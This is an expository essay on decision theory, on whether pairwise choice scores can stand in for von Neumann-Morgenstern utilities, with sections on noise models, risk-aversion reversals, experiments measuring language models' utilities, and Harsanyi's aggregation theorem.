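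Suppose Eve turns down the gamble only because each extra franc is worth less to her than the last. For her, the value of a sum is its square root, so 500,000 francs is worth 707 and 1,500,000 is worth 1,225. The gamble has an average value of 612, so she takes the sure money. Finn values every franc equally but dislikes risk itself, and his choices between gambles also happen to maximise the expected square root of the money. Either of them would exchange the gamble for any sure sum above 375,000 francs. They would agree about every other gamble too, so their choices between gambles could not reveal which of them dislikes risk itself.

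A question that involves no risk might reveal it. If we asked whether going from nothing to 500,000 francs matters as much as going from 500,000 to 1,000,000, Finn would say yes. Eve would say that the first step matters more than twice as much, because it is worth 707 to her and the second is worth 293.

Let v be a scale of strength of preference that does not involve risk, and let u be the person's vNM utility. Then u = g(v) for some increasing function g. Eve has a curved v and a straight g, and Finn has the reverse. Lottery choices reveal u, which combines v and g, so we need other information about v to separate the two.

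### Two notions of measurable utility

Bouyssou and Vansnick describe how economists came to confuse u with v. Before the 1930s, many economists used a utility scale whose differences stood for differences in satisfaction. Their successors found this scale hard to measure and unnecessary. When von Neumann and Morgenstern then derived a scale with meaningful differences from choices between lotteries, it seemed to be the old scale again. Economists also commonly assumed that each extra unit of wealth brings less satisfaction, which makes v flatten out, and that people are risk-averse, which makes u flatten out. This similarity in shape probably added to the confusion.

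Early economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Alfred Marshall used utility to analyse choices between options without risk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced a utility index for choices between risky options. In *Classic and Current Notions of 'Measurable Utility'* (1954), Daniel Ellsberg explained why the two are different concepts even though both scales are "measurable".

The distinction also affected whether expected utility theory was plausible. The French economist Maurice Allais argued at a conference in Paris in 1952 that any theory of risk must account for how widely the possible satisfactions are spread around their average. If vNM utility is just satisfaction, maximising its expected value ignores that spread. Leonard Savage replied that nobody could identify a scale of satisfaction without reference to risk. Others replied that vNM utility isn't satisfaction and already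 reflects a person's attitude to the spread. For example, Finn's satisfaction rises at a constant rate as his money increases, and his dislike of a wide spread appears in the curve of his vNM utility.

The mistaken reading of vNM utility has some simple algebra behind it, which Baccelli and Mongin set out. Suppose a person prefers a coin toss between w and z to a coin toss between x and y. Then

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(x) + ½u(y)

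and rearranging the terms gives

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z)

Many economists concluded that the person prefers w to x more strongly than y to z. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa rejected this inference in *Games and Decisions* (1957). The vNM axioms concern only how a person ranks lotteries, not how much more the person likes one thing than another, and rearranging an inequality can't change that. As Baccelli and Mongin point out, interpreting utility differences as strengths of preference requires further axioms that connect the two.

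On Ben's vNM scale, the step from W to M is 0.8 and the step from M to B is 0.2. The first step is larger, which means only that he prefers M to a coin toss between W and B. It doesn't follow that getting M instead of W matters four times as much to him as getting B instead of M.

Interpreting a gap between choice scores as strength of preference requires an assumption about how errors arise. Interpreting a difference between vNM utilities this way requires a different assumption, about why people accept or refuse risks. Someone who uses choice scores as vNM utilities because both "measure strength of preference" needs both assumptions.

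### Must two scales with the same uniqueness agree?

vNM utilities and Debreu's scale are both unique up to a positive affine transformation, but this does not imply that they are the same apart from the choice of zero and unit. According to Bouyssou and Vansnick, however, Allais always maintained that a vNM utility function, if one exists, must be a positive affine transformation of the scale of strength of preference, and he offered several proofs.

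But two scales can have the same kind of uniqueness and measure different things. Suppose a cold jar is put in boiling water, and its temperature is 20 degrees Celsius at noon, 60 degrees five minutes later, and 80 degrees after another five minutes. Clock time and Celsius temperature both have an arbitrary zero and unit, and both put these three moments in the same order. Yet the middle reading is halfway between the other two in time and two-thirds of the way in temperature, and changing the zero or unit of either scale cannot remove this difference.

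Like Debreu's scale, vNM utility is unique only within one way of representing the data. Baccelli and Mongin call it "relatively cardinal", because its spacing is fixed only if we insist on ranking lotteries by expected utility. Other numbers give the same ranking. For example, if we squared every lottery's expected utility (with the worst outcome at 0), the ranking wouldn't change, but the number for a lottery would no longer be the average of the numbers for its prizes.

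Ben's equivalent scores are another example. They rank all his lotteries correctly and place M halfway between W and B. But a coin toss between W and B has an equivalent score of 0.46, while the average of the two outcomes' scores is 1. His choice scores are therefore a valid scale for his preferences, and they give wrong predictions only when someone averages them as if they were vNM utilities.

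### Should attitudes to risk follow strength of preference?

A better argument for treating the scales as the same appeals to rationality. If going from W to M matters as much to Ben as going from M to B, then compared with M, a coin toss between W and B gives him an even chance of gaining or losing the same amount. It seems he should be indifferent between the toss and M. By demanding an 80% chance of B, he gives more weight to a loss than to a gain he considers equally important.

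Bouyssou and Vansnick formalize this idea as a midpoint condition, under which, whenever a person finds y exactly as good as a coin toss between x and z, the step from x to y matters to that person as much as the step from y to z. They assume that for every lottery there is a sure outcome that the person finds equally good, which is reasonable for sums of money. They prove that, if both scales exist, u and v agree, meaning that u is a positive affine transformation of v, if and only if the midpoint condition holds.

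The proof works by repeatedly finding midpoints. We set both scales to 0 at the worst outcome and 1 at the best. The outcome that is as good as a coin toss between these two has a vNM utility of ½, and the condition gives it a strength-of-preference value of ½ as well. In the same way, a coin toss between this middle outcome and the worst one identifies an outcome with value ¼ on both scales, and a coin toss between the middle outcome and the best one identifies an outcome with value ¾. Repeating this shows that the scales agree at every eighth, every sixteenth and so on. Since both scales rank outcomes in the same order, they must also agree everywhere in between.

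The condition may never apply when there are only a few outcomes. If W, M and B are the only outcomes, Ben finds none of them exactly as good as a coin toss between the other two, so he satisfies the condition trivially, even if M is halfway between W and B in strength of preference.

When there are only a few outcomes, knowing which differences between them are larger doesn't determine a scale either. Bouyssou and Vansnick give an example in which three outcomes have vNM utilities of 0, 1 and 3 and strength-of-preference values of 0, 1 and 4. Both sets of numbers put the differences in the same order, but neither is a positive affine transformation of the other.

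Bouyssou and Vansnick argue that the midpoint condition requires little more of a rational person than the vNM axioms do. They imagine someone who accepts the axioms, can compare strengths of preference, and still has a u that differs from v. This person would probably explain the difference by the thrill or dread of taking a risk, or the regret and disappointment that might follow. But they point out that the existing models of those feelings all conflict with a strict reading of the axioms. They knew of no clear explanation for a difference between u and v that was consistent with the axioms.

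This gives Ben reason to explain himself, but it doesn't show that he is inconsistent. Bouyssou and Vansnick's own mathematics allows for a consistent person like him. They consider the assumption that if every prize in a lottery improves by the same amount on the v scale, the sure outcome that is as good as the lottery improves by that amount too. Allais believed that this assumption would force u and v to agree, but Bouyssou and Vansnick show that, for smooth scales of money, it also allows u to be an exponential function of v.

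Ben's φ has this exponential form. If his choice scores happen to measure his strength of preference, a coin toss between outcomes with scores of 0 and 2 is as good to him as a sure outcome with a score of 0.46, and a coin toss between scores of 1 and 3 is as good as a sure 1.46. He is equally cautious at low and high scores, and he satisfies every vNM axiom.

He could say that he prefers to make sure of a decent result, even when he stands to gain as much as he stands to lose. A critic could reply that the step from W to M evidently matters more to him, and that we should correct our estimate of v. This is hard to settle without deciding what counts as evidence about v. If choices between gambles always override any other evidence about v, then u and v agree by definition, and we learn nothing about choice scores from their agreement. If people can compare strengths of preference without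 thinking about gambles, then u and v can differ, and someone who thinks they shouldn't needs an argument.

Some decision theorists doubt that people can make such comparisons. Allais asked people whether they would prefer inheriting 400 million to inheriting 200 million more strongly than they would prefer 300 million to 100 million. Bouyssou and Vansnick report that Mark Machina said he would answer by asking what the question meant.

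Experimenters have nevertheless tried to measure both scales in the same people. They measure v by asking people to rate outcomes numerically or to name an outcome halfway in value between two others, and they measure u with lotteries. Most of the studies that Bouyssou and Vansnick review found large differences between u and v, and participants who were asked about the differences attributed them to features of risky situations. A 1983 study by Roman Krzysztofowicz found that an exponential curve could often link the two scales.

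The evidence is less decisive than this suggests. Mark McCord and Richard de Neufville (1983) found that the gap between a person's u and v was about as large as the gap between two versions of u obtained from the same person with different lottery questions. At least some of the disagreement between u and v may therefore come from the measuring methods. Bouyssou and Vansnick think that such interviews partly construct people's preferences, so they draw no firm conclusion about whether real people satisfy the midpoint condition. They still think an adviser can legitimately treat u and v as one scale when helping a client organise their preferences. But the client can accept or reject the condition, while a rater who only picks between pairs of options has no chance to do so.

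Even if a rational person's u always equals v, her choice scores may not measure either. For example, the donor's scores for curing 10, 20 and 40 people are 0, 1 and 2, although every cure matters equally to her. If her attitude to risk follows her strength of preference, she will choose a gamble with a 40% chance of curing 40 people and a 60% chance of curing 10 over curing 20 for certain, because the gamble cures 22 people on average. But the gamble's average score is 0.8, against 1 for the sure option, so an analyst who used her scores would expect her to refuse it.

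### Would more comparisons settle it?

Repeating the same comparisons would make Ben's choice scores more accurate, but it would tell us nothing about φ.

Adding more sure outcomes doesn't help either. Suppose we ask Ben about a thousand sums of money from one franc to a million. We would get a detailed curve of his choice scores against money, and it might look like the utility curves in economics textbooks. But for any increasing φ, a person could have the same thousand scores and vNM utilities equal to φ of those scores. Each extra outcome also adds another unknown, its vNM utility.

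We could learn much more from a few choices involving lotteries. With three outcomes, the only unknown is the utility of M, and we could find it with a standard gamble. We would offer Ben a choice between M for certain and a lottery over the other two outcomes, then vary the chance of B until he chooses each option equally often. We don't need to know how the noise in his choices is distributed, as long as we assume that he chooses each option equally often when he is indifferent.

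The lotteries have to come with stated probabilities. Many options that an analyst lists as outcomes are gambles, such as having an operation or joining a new company. Suppose a patient picks surgery over medication 73% of the time, which puts surgery one unit higher on her choice scale. She may be confident that the operation will succeed, or she may expect it to fail quite often and be willing to take the risk. Her attitude to risk has influenced the score, but we can't infer that attitude from the score without knowing what chance of success she had in mind.

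## When the two scales agree

Choices between sure outcomes don't reveal a person's attitude to risk, so choice scores match vNM utilities only if some further fact connects the two. One candidate is the linking assumption that a person compares lotteries by their expected utilities, and that the noise in the comparison acts on the difference between them. If this holds, a choice score is a vNM utility divided by the person's temperature. Economists often build the assumption into their models for estimating attitudes to risk, but experiments give it only partial support.

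### Noise on expected utility

According to the linking assumption, for any lotteries L and K,

P(L over K) = F((EU(L) − EU(K)) / τ)

Here F is an increasing function with F(0) = ½, so the person picks each of two equally good lotteries half the time. The same F and τ must apply to every pair of lotteries, including sure outcomes.

The expected utility of a sure outcome x is u(x). If F is the logistic function σ, the formula for two sure outcomes is therefore

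P(x over y) = σ((u(x) − u(y)) / τ)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with s(x) = u(x)/τ + c, where c is the same for every outcome. The scores are a positive affine transformation of the utilities and preserve the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes. The same reasoning applies to a Thurstonian model with normally distributed errors.

The unit mismatch remains because each person's scores are their utilities divided by their own temperature. Ana and Cleo both satisfy the linking assumption, but Cleo's scores are half the size of Ana's.

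Ben's choice scores are not proportional to his vNM utilities. His utilities for W, M and B are 0, 0.8 and 1, so proportional scores would put four times as large a gap between W and M as between M and B, at any temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, his scores would be 0, 1.6 and 2, and he would pick M over W 83% of the time and B over M 60% of the time. He actually picks the better outcome 73% of the time in both cases, which means the two gaps in his scores are equal.

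Choices between sure outcomes can't test the assumption on their own, so we add some lotteries to the options and fit scores to everything together. If the assumption holds, each lottery's score should be the average of its prizes' scores, weighted by their probabilities. A coin toss between W and B should then score 1 for both Ana and Ben. It does for Ana, but for Ben it scores 0.46.

The economist Pavlo Blavatskyy gave the assumption an axiomatic basis in 2008. His stochastic utility theorem lists conditions on choice probabilities that hold exactly when those probabilities are a non-decreasing function of differences in expected utility. Some resemble the vNM axioms of completeness, transitivity and continuity. Another requires that if a person chooses two lotteries equally often over each other, they also choose them equally often over any third lottery. The condition that most strongly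 links noise to risk applies when two lotteries contain the same chance of the same prize. Replacing that prize in both lotteries with the same new prize must leave the choice probability unchanged, because the shared part cancels when we subtract one expected utility from the other.

Ben violates this last condition. When he is offered W for certain or a coin toss between M and W, he takes the toss 58% of the time. Both options include a 50% chance of W. If we replace that W with B, he chooses between a toss for W or B and a toss for M or B, and he takes the second 71% of the time. The difference in expected utility is 0.4 in both cases. His vNM preferences are consistent, but his errors depend on something other than that difference.

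### Other places for the noise

The vNM axioms do not restrict mistakes. Economists have proposed several alternatives to the linking assumption. These often make similar predictions about gambles but very different ones about sure outcomes. We can compare them using a person whose vNM utility for money is the square root of the amount, so that 100, 400 and 900 francs have utilities of 10, 20 and 30.

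One rival model adds the noise to certainty equivalents. A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that the person finds exactly as good as the lottery. The certainty equivalent of a sure 400 francs is just 400 francs, so when a person chooses between sure sums, the noise is added to the difference in money. The choice scores for sure sums are therefore proportional to francs, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

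In the random risk parameter model, a person's attitude to risk varies from one choice to the next, but each choice follows their attitude at that moment without error. They may waver between a gamble and a sure sum, but they always take 400 francs over 100, because no attitude to risk makes less money better. No finite Bradley-Terry scores fit these choices, because finite scores give every option some chance of being chosen.

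In a third rival model, the temperature depends on the menu, meaning the two options on offer. Nathaniel Wilcox's contextual utility model divides the difference in expected utility by the utility range between the best and worst prizes on the menu. When both options are sure sums, that range equals the difference, so the ratio is always 1. The person therefore picks the larger sum with the same probability in every pair, which no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce.

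| What the noise acts on | Choices among 100, 400 and 900 francs for certain |
|---|---|
| Expected utility (linking assumption) | The two score gaps are equal, like the gaps between 10, 20 and 30 |
| Certainty equivalents | The score gaps are in the ratio 300 to 500 |
| The risk parameter | The person always takes the larger sum, so there are no finite scores |
| Expected utility divided by the menu's range | The person takes the larger sum equally often in all three pairs |

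Only in the first case do the scores tell us anything about this person's attitude to risk.

Outcomes with no obvious order, such as careers or holiday destinations, can also be modelled with random expected utility. This kind of model adds an error to the utility of each outcome instead of each lottery, as Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026) explain in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. On each occasion, the person draws new utilities and correctly calculates every lottery's expected utility from them. For choices between certain outcomes, this is the same as the linking assumption. If the errors are independent and follow the same bell curve, the person also picks a lottery more than half the time exactly when it has the higher expected utility, calculated from the average utilities. A Thurstonian model of choices between certain outcomes then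 finds the right shape, even though the noise isn't added to expected utility. The linking assumption is therefore sufficient but not necessary for the scales to agree in shape.

### Making both prizes less likely

The linking assumption and random expected utility predict different choices when the chances of winning shrink. Ana picks B over M 73% of the time. Suppose she instead chooses between a 10% chance of B and a 10% chance of M, with W otherwise. Under the linking assumption, the difference in expected utility falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and she picks the chance of B only 52% of the time. Under random expected utility, she still picks it 73% of the time.

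Echenique and Tserenjigmid consider the first prediction a defect. In one of their examples, a person satisfies the linking assumption with errors of limited size, and always prefers a 90% chance of $30 to a sure $10. When both chances are divided by four, the same person picks the $10 option 21% of the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also point out that the linking assumption allows people to choose options that are plainly worse. For example, Ana would choose a 50% chance of B over a 51% chance of B almost half the time. A real person would find this choice easy despite the tiny difference in value, like Savage's boy comparing two bicycles.

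These predictions matter for testing expected utility. Suppose someone chooses between 3,000 francs for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and later between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The second choice divides both chances in the first by four, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both. But many people prefer the sure sum in the first choice and the chance of 4,000 in the second, a pattern called the common ratio effect.

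Under the linking assumption, someone who takes the sure sum 80% of the time in the first choice might take the smaller prize only 60% of the time in the second, so a fall in the percentage is not evidence against expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore recommend checking whether the more popular option changes. Across 143 experiments, it changed in the direction of the common ratio effect in 41% and in the opposite direction in 7%.

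If one person's usual choice changes in this way, that person violates both the linking assumption and expected utility theory, and so has no vNM utilities for the choice scores to match. But many of these experiments record the choices of a group, and a group's majority can switch even if every member satisfies the linking assumption. Suppose 70% of people slightly prefer the sure sum and pick it 73% of the time, while the other 30% strongly prefer the gamble and pick the sure sum 2% of the time. Overall, 52% of choices favour the sure sum. When both chances of winning are cut to a quarter of their original values, the two groups pick the smaller prize 56% and 27% of the time, which is 47% of choices overall.

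The choice of gambles also matters. Echenique and Tserenjigmid also applied their test to experiments by Christina McGranaghan and colleagues, which covered a wider range of sums and probabilities. They found the common ratio effect in 10% of cases and the reverse effect in another 10%. Expected utility seems to fail for some well-known gambles, but we can't tell from the evidence how often it fails in general.

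### Anne and Bob

Another way to test the linking assumption is to compare people with different attitudes to risk. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, call one lottery safer than another if it has the same average payoff but is less spread out. A risk-aversion reversal occurs when the more risk-averse of two people chooses the safer lottery less often.

In the main example, Anne and Bob choose between a sure sum and an even chance of two other sums. Both satisfy the linking assumption, with normally distributed errors. Both also have constant relative risk aversion, so multiplying all the sums by the same number doesn't change their preferences. The usual formula for such utilities is u(x) = x^(1−a)/(1−a), where a larger value of a means more aversion to risk. Anne's a is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.3, so she is more cautious. Her errors have a variance of 0.5 and his have a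 variance of 1, so she is also more precise. The table shows how often each takes the sure sum.

| Sure sum against an even chance of two others | Anne | Bob | Anne, all sums tripled | Bob, all sums tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 against 4 or 12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| 10 against 4 or 16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| 14 against 6 or 22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

At the original stakes, Anne takes the sure sum more often than Bob in all three cases. When the stakes triple, Bob takes it more often than Anne, although neither person's preferences have changed. Both prefer the sure sum, but tripling every sum multiplies Anne's utility differences by 3^0.2, or about 1.25, and Bob's by 3^0.7, or about 2.16. Since their temperatures stay the same, Bob now chooses the option he prefers much more reliably than before. For the first pair, he begins to take the sure sum more often than Anne once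 the stakes have roughly doubled.

This pattern seems implausible in general, since it would make the people most cautious about small sums the least cautious about large ones. Sung and Wincelberg also cite a 2017 experiment by Bruner that found the opposite, with more risk-averse people choosing the more spread-out option less often.

Changing the two temperatures only postpones the reversal. Multiplying all the sums by k multiplies the ratio of Bob's utility differences to Anne's by the square root of k, which exceeds any fixed ratio between their temperatures once k is large enough. Sung and Wincelberg prove that the problem remains if Anne and Bob have differently shaped error curves, or if the temperature depends on the menu, provided that similar menus have similar temperatures. They also show that applying the noise to certainty equivalents is equivalent to using a menu-dependent temperature,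 so the problem remains in that case too. The same results hold for constant absolute risk aversion, the other standard family, in which adding the same amount to every sum leaves preferences unchanged.

The proof doesn't cover some noise models, such as those in which the temperature can jump between similar menus. This happens if people pick their preferred lottery with a fixed probability, no matter how much better it is. Random risk parameter models avoid these reversals too, but only because they predict that every risk-averse person always picks the safer lottery, so nobody's choices vary in the comparisons that the test concerns.

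Within the class that the proof covers, reversals are inevitable exactly when the ratio of Bob's second derivative to Anne's, which compares how sharply their utility curves bend, has no upper limit. If the ratio never exceeds some number k, then k times Anne's utility minus Bob's is a concave function, so its expected value is never lower for a safer lottery. This means that k times Anne's gain in expected utility from choosing the safer lottery is at least as large as Bob's gain. If her temperature is 1/k times his and their errors have the same shape, she always picks the safer lottery at least as often as he does.

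Two families of utility functions satisfy this condition. In the first, a person's absolute risk aversion at wealth x is 1/(α + βx), where people may differ in α but must share β. In the second, everyone's utility is a weighted mixture of the same two functions, with more weight on the more concave one for more cautious people. For example, Anne's utility might be 80% logarithm and 20% square root, and Bob's 30% logarithm and 70% square root.

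The theorem counts against combining the linking assumption with the usual utility formulas, but not against the assumption itself. It also requires stakes that can grow without limit. If no payoff in Anne and Bob's choices exceeds 66, the largest sum in the table after tripling, their curvature ratio stays below about 3.05. Reversals then never occur if Anne's temperature is at most about a third of Bob's. So the scales can agree in shape for a fixed list of outcomes without any reversals, but only if the more cautious person's temperature is low enough relative to the other's, measured on the scale set by the utility formula.

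*Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (Keffert and Schweizer, 2024) argues that critics of noisy-choice models have sometimes demanded too much. Suppose we add a little risk to a lottery's best prizes and leave its worst prize alone. An extremely cautious person judges both lotteries almost entirely by their worst prize, so they hardly care which one they get. A moderately cautious person cares more and may reasonably pick the safer one more often. This defence works for some reversals but not for Anne and Bob's, because the sure sum there is better than the gamble's worst prize, and that difference should matter more to a more cautious person. Keffert and Schweizer themselves warn against adding noise to expected utility if everyone must have the same temperature.

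### Which model fits most people?

They also compared five noise models using choices made by 253 people in Denmark in an earlier study. Each person answered 24 or 40 questions, mostly choosing between two gambles, such as one paying 3,850 or 100 and another paying 2,000 or 1,600. The models were the linking assumption, its three rivals, and a new model in which the noise acts on the amount of money that would make the worse gamble as good as the better one. All five used constant relative risk aversion and allowed for some accidental answers. The table shows how many people each model fitted best.

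| What the noise acts on | Each person has their own noise level | Everyone has the same noise level |
|---|---|---|
| Money needed to make the gambles equally good | 104 | 47 |
| The risk parameter | 102 | 51 |
| Expected utility (linking assumption) | 99 | 32 |
| Expected utility divided by the menu's range | 68 | 60 |
| Certainty equivalents | 60 | 63 |

The first column adds up to more than 253 because several models can fit the same person equally well. For example, 38 people made no mistakes that any of the models would need to explain. The top three models are too close for these data to establish which is right. In the second column, certainty equivalents lead by three people, although Keffert and Schweizer rank the model that divides by the menu's range first in their text.

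The linking assumption does much worse when everyone must have the same temperature. It fits the fewest people, and its estimates of risk aversion fall in a narrower range, between −1 and 1. For all but 89 people, the estimate differs by more than 0.2 from the estimate with individual temperatures. An individual temperature reflects how carefully a person chooses, but it also corrects for the standard utility formula, which gives people with different attitudes to risk utility differences of very different sizes. The estimates cannot separate these two effects, just as choice scores cannot separate Cleo's noise from her stakes, so these results don't show that people differ greatly in how carefully they choose.

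With individual temperatures, all five models gave similar estimates of risk aversion within the range that the questions could measure. So the noise model may not matter much to a researcher who has choices between gambles, but it matters far more to one who has only choices between sure outcomes. The model in the first row of the table and the one with certainty equivalents both imply that choice scores for sure sums are proportional to the money, whatever the person's attitude to risk.

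The Danish data can't show which model describes sure outcomes, because only four of the 40 questions offered two sure sums, and in each of those one sum was larger. A better test would offer outcomes that people waver between, such as holiday destinations, along with lotteries over those outcomes. Researchers have run a test of this kind on language models.

### Lotteries on a language model's scale

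*Utility Engineering* asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers fitted a Thurstonian scale to the choices. They also offered the models lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and estimated each lottery's utility U(L) from the models' choices. They then compared U(L) with the average utility of the lottery's prizes, weighted by their probabilities.

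The average gap between the two numbers was smaller for larger, more capable models. The same trend appeared for events whose probabilities the model had to judge for itself. For example, a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election is a lottery over the possible winners. For these events, the correlation between the gap and a model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, was −67.6%.

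This tests the scale's shape, and Ben would fail it. If the gap is close to zero across many kinds of lotteries, we can use the fitted scale to predict choices under risk, at least for those kinds. A gap that tends to shrink is weaker evidence, since it can still be large.

The average gap also depends on which lotteries the researchers choose. If a lottery's two prizes have utilities of 1 and 1.1, and its own utility lies between them, the gap cannot exceed 0.1 whatever the model's attitude to risk. Lotteries whose prizes are far apart in utility provide a harder test.

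The result doesn't automatically extend to Bradley-Terry scores either. The Thurstonian model gives each outcome its own amount of noise. When an outcome is noisier, its mean must be further from another outcome's mean to produce the same choice frequency. A Bradley-Terry model uses a single temperature, so it may space the same outcomes differently, and its scores could fail the test even if the fitted Thurstonian means pass.

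Some of the noise may come from the order in which the options are listed, rather than from wavering between them. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers, so a model that always picks the first option is recorded as choosing each option half the time, as if it were indifferent. This is a sensible way to remove the effect of order, but the resulting frequencies partly measure how much order influences the model.

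Even a gap of zero would not determine the unit of a model's utilities. Multiplying them all by 10 would leave the gap at zero, so we cannot use the test to establish that one model has more at stake than another.

The same study shows why testing the shape matters. When the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, the fitted utilities often followed a logarithmic curve, on which 20 lives are halfway between 10 and 40. If the linking assumption holds, a model with this curve is indifferent between saving 20 people for certain and a coin toss that saves 10 or 40, although the toss saves 25 on average. But the model might prefer the coin toss, like the donor comparing cures. To find out, we would need to give it choices that include lotteries over lives.

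The study's best-known finding depends less on whether the two scales agree. The study estimated that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. That exchange rate comes from the numbers of lives in each country that have equal fitted utilities. Stretching the scale unevenly would change the spacing between outcomes, but outcomes with equal utilities would stay equal.

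### Risk and consistency in newer models

A language model's choice scores can sometimes be observed directly. When a model must answer with a single letter, A or B, the difference between the two letters' logits is the log-odds of the choice at temperature 1. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* uses this difference to study choices between investments with different expected returns and standard deviations. It estimates the same quantities from repeated choices for models whose developers keep the logits hidden.

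The analysis assumes that logits are a positive constant, κ, times a utility that rises with the average return and falls with β times the average squared return. This amounts to the linking assumption plus a particular utility function. The risk-aversion parameter β is a ratio of two estimated coefficients, so κ and the temperature cancel out. We can therefore compare β between models despite the unit mismatch. All twelve models were risk-averse, to different degrees.

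The models also ranked investments consistently, passing nearly all the tests of whether their choices were transitive, changed smoothly, and favoured higher returns and less risk. They did worse when the researchers changed the position of an option or added a third investment that was inferior to both others. These changes often left the ranking unchanged but altered the size of the logit gap. This is a serious problem for choice scores, because the linking assumption gives a meaning to the size of each gap. If an irrelevant investment can widen the gap between two others, the gap doesn't measure only how much better one of them is.

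None of these tests covers the vNM independence axiom, which concerns mixing lotteries and differs from the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested all four vNM axioms in *Sparks of Rationality*. They found that models complied more often when they could reason at length before answering, and that models answering without such reasoning often failed basic requirements. Those models may have no vNM utility function for the choice scores to match.

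When Tak and colleagues offered a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, a choice between a sure sum and a gamble, it almost always picked the option with the higher average payoff. It weighted payoffs by close to their stated probabilities, and its estimated utility for money was close to a straight line. But such consistent choices make it harder to use noise to estimate how far apart the options are, since a model that always makes the same choice has no finite Bradley-Terry score gaps. When the prompt told the model to feel fear, it almost never gambled, so a utility function estimated under one prompt may not apply under another.

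The same model strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance, even when the researchers matched the expected values. This is a reason for caution about events with unstated probabilities, such as elections, because a model may average utilities accurately over stated probabilities and still avoid options whose probabilities it doesn't know.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether fitted utilities also predict how hard a model works. They fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models, and these utilities predicted held-out choices with 94.4% average accuracy. This confirms that the models had consistent rankings, but it isn't evidence about the spacing between options, because any increasing transformation of the utilities would predict the same winner in every pair.

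The researchers then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations. They told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome that was either high or low on that model's own scale. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome the writer had been told about. Work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

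The models could do better work, since their work won 76.8% of the time when the prompt urged them to make an effort. They also responded to some consequences, since work done for a harmful cause won only 40.5% of the time against work with no cause attached. The models may not have believed the sponsor would pay, or their preferences may affect their choices but not the quality of their writing.

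This makes the utilities harder to interpret as stakes, though it doesn't contradict the linking assumption, which concerns only choices between options. A model could choose consistently between outcomes, and even average their utilities correctly over lotteries, without those utilities measuring how much it has to gain from any outcome.

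## Harsanyi's theorem with choice scores in place of vNM utilities

Harsanyi's theorem gives a reason to add up people's vNM utilities. That reason may not apply to choice scores, which can differ from utilities in shape, unit, or both. If the shape is wrong, a planner who adds up scores may choose something that everyone affected would rather avoid. If only the unit is wrong, this cannot happen, but some people's interests count for more than others', and the theorem doesn't justify that.

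### The premises

The theorem is about a fixed group of people and a set of lotteries whose outcomes affect them. It has three premises:

- Each member's preferences among the lotteries satisfy the vNM axioms.
- Society's preferences among the same lotteries satisfy them too. "Society" can be a government, a committee or a single planner who ranks the lotteries on the group's behalf.
- The ex ante Pareto principle holds. If everyone prefers one lottery to another, so does society, and if everyone is indifferent, so is society. "Ex ante" means that people compare the lotteries before they know the results.

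Harsanyi concluded that society's vNM utility V is a weighted sum of the members' vNM utilities. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, write this as

V(x) = a₁u₁(x) + a₂u₂(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b

for every outcome x, where the a's are the weights and b is a constant. The part of the Pareto principle about indifference is enough to prove the formula, but it allows weights of zero or less. A society that wanted Ana to do badly could give her a weight of −1 and still be indifferent whenever everyone else was. Fleurbaey and Mongin therefore also consider a strong Pareto principle, under which society must prefer a lottery if at least one member prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. The weights can then all be positive.

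### Why society has to add

The proof is easiest to follow with two people. Suppose Ana and Cleo can each get W, M or B, in any combination. Each has a vNM utility of 0 for getting W, 0.5 for M and 1 for B, and neither cares what the other gets. Let V be society's expected utility, and set it to 0 when both get W.

Society's ranking can depend only on the two women's expected utilities. If Ana's expected utility is the same under two lotteries, and so is Cleo's, both women are indifferent between them, so society must be indifferent too. We can therefore write V = G(U_Ana, U_Cleo) for some function G. So far, G could be the product of the two utilities or the smaller of the two.

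Mixing lotteries rules out those possibilities. If a fair coin toss decides between lotteries L and K, each woman's expected utility from the toss is halfway between her expected utilities from L and K. Society's preferences satisfy the vNM axioms, so the value of V for the toss is also halfway between its values for L and K. The same is true for any other probabilities, so G must turn a weighted average of the women's expected utilities into the same weighted average of the values of V.

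Now let a be society's utility when only Ana gets B and c its utility when only Cleo does, with the other woman getting W in each case. Compare two coin tosses. One gives B to one of the women and W to the other, and the other gives both women B or both women W. Each woman has a 50% chance of B either way, so both are indifferent, and society must be indifferent as well. The toss that separates them has a social utility of (a + c)/2. The toss that treats them alike is worth half of society's utility when both get B, so that utility must be a + c. Similarly, M for Ana is as good to her as a coin toss between B and W, so if Cleo gets W in both cases, society's utility for M is a/2. Continuing in this way gives

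V = a × U_Ana + c × U_Cleo

for every lottery.

In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag (2024) say that Harsanyi's original proof has a mistake, which led other economists to publish new proofs. Peitler and Schlag's own proof uses a similar comparison but doesn't require every combination of outcomes to be possible. Suppose that for every member, the utility of some outcome z equals the utility of w plus that of x minus that of y. Every member is then indifferent between a coin toss for w or x and a coin toss for y or z. Society must be indifferent too, so its utility for z follows the same formula.

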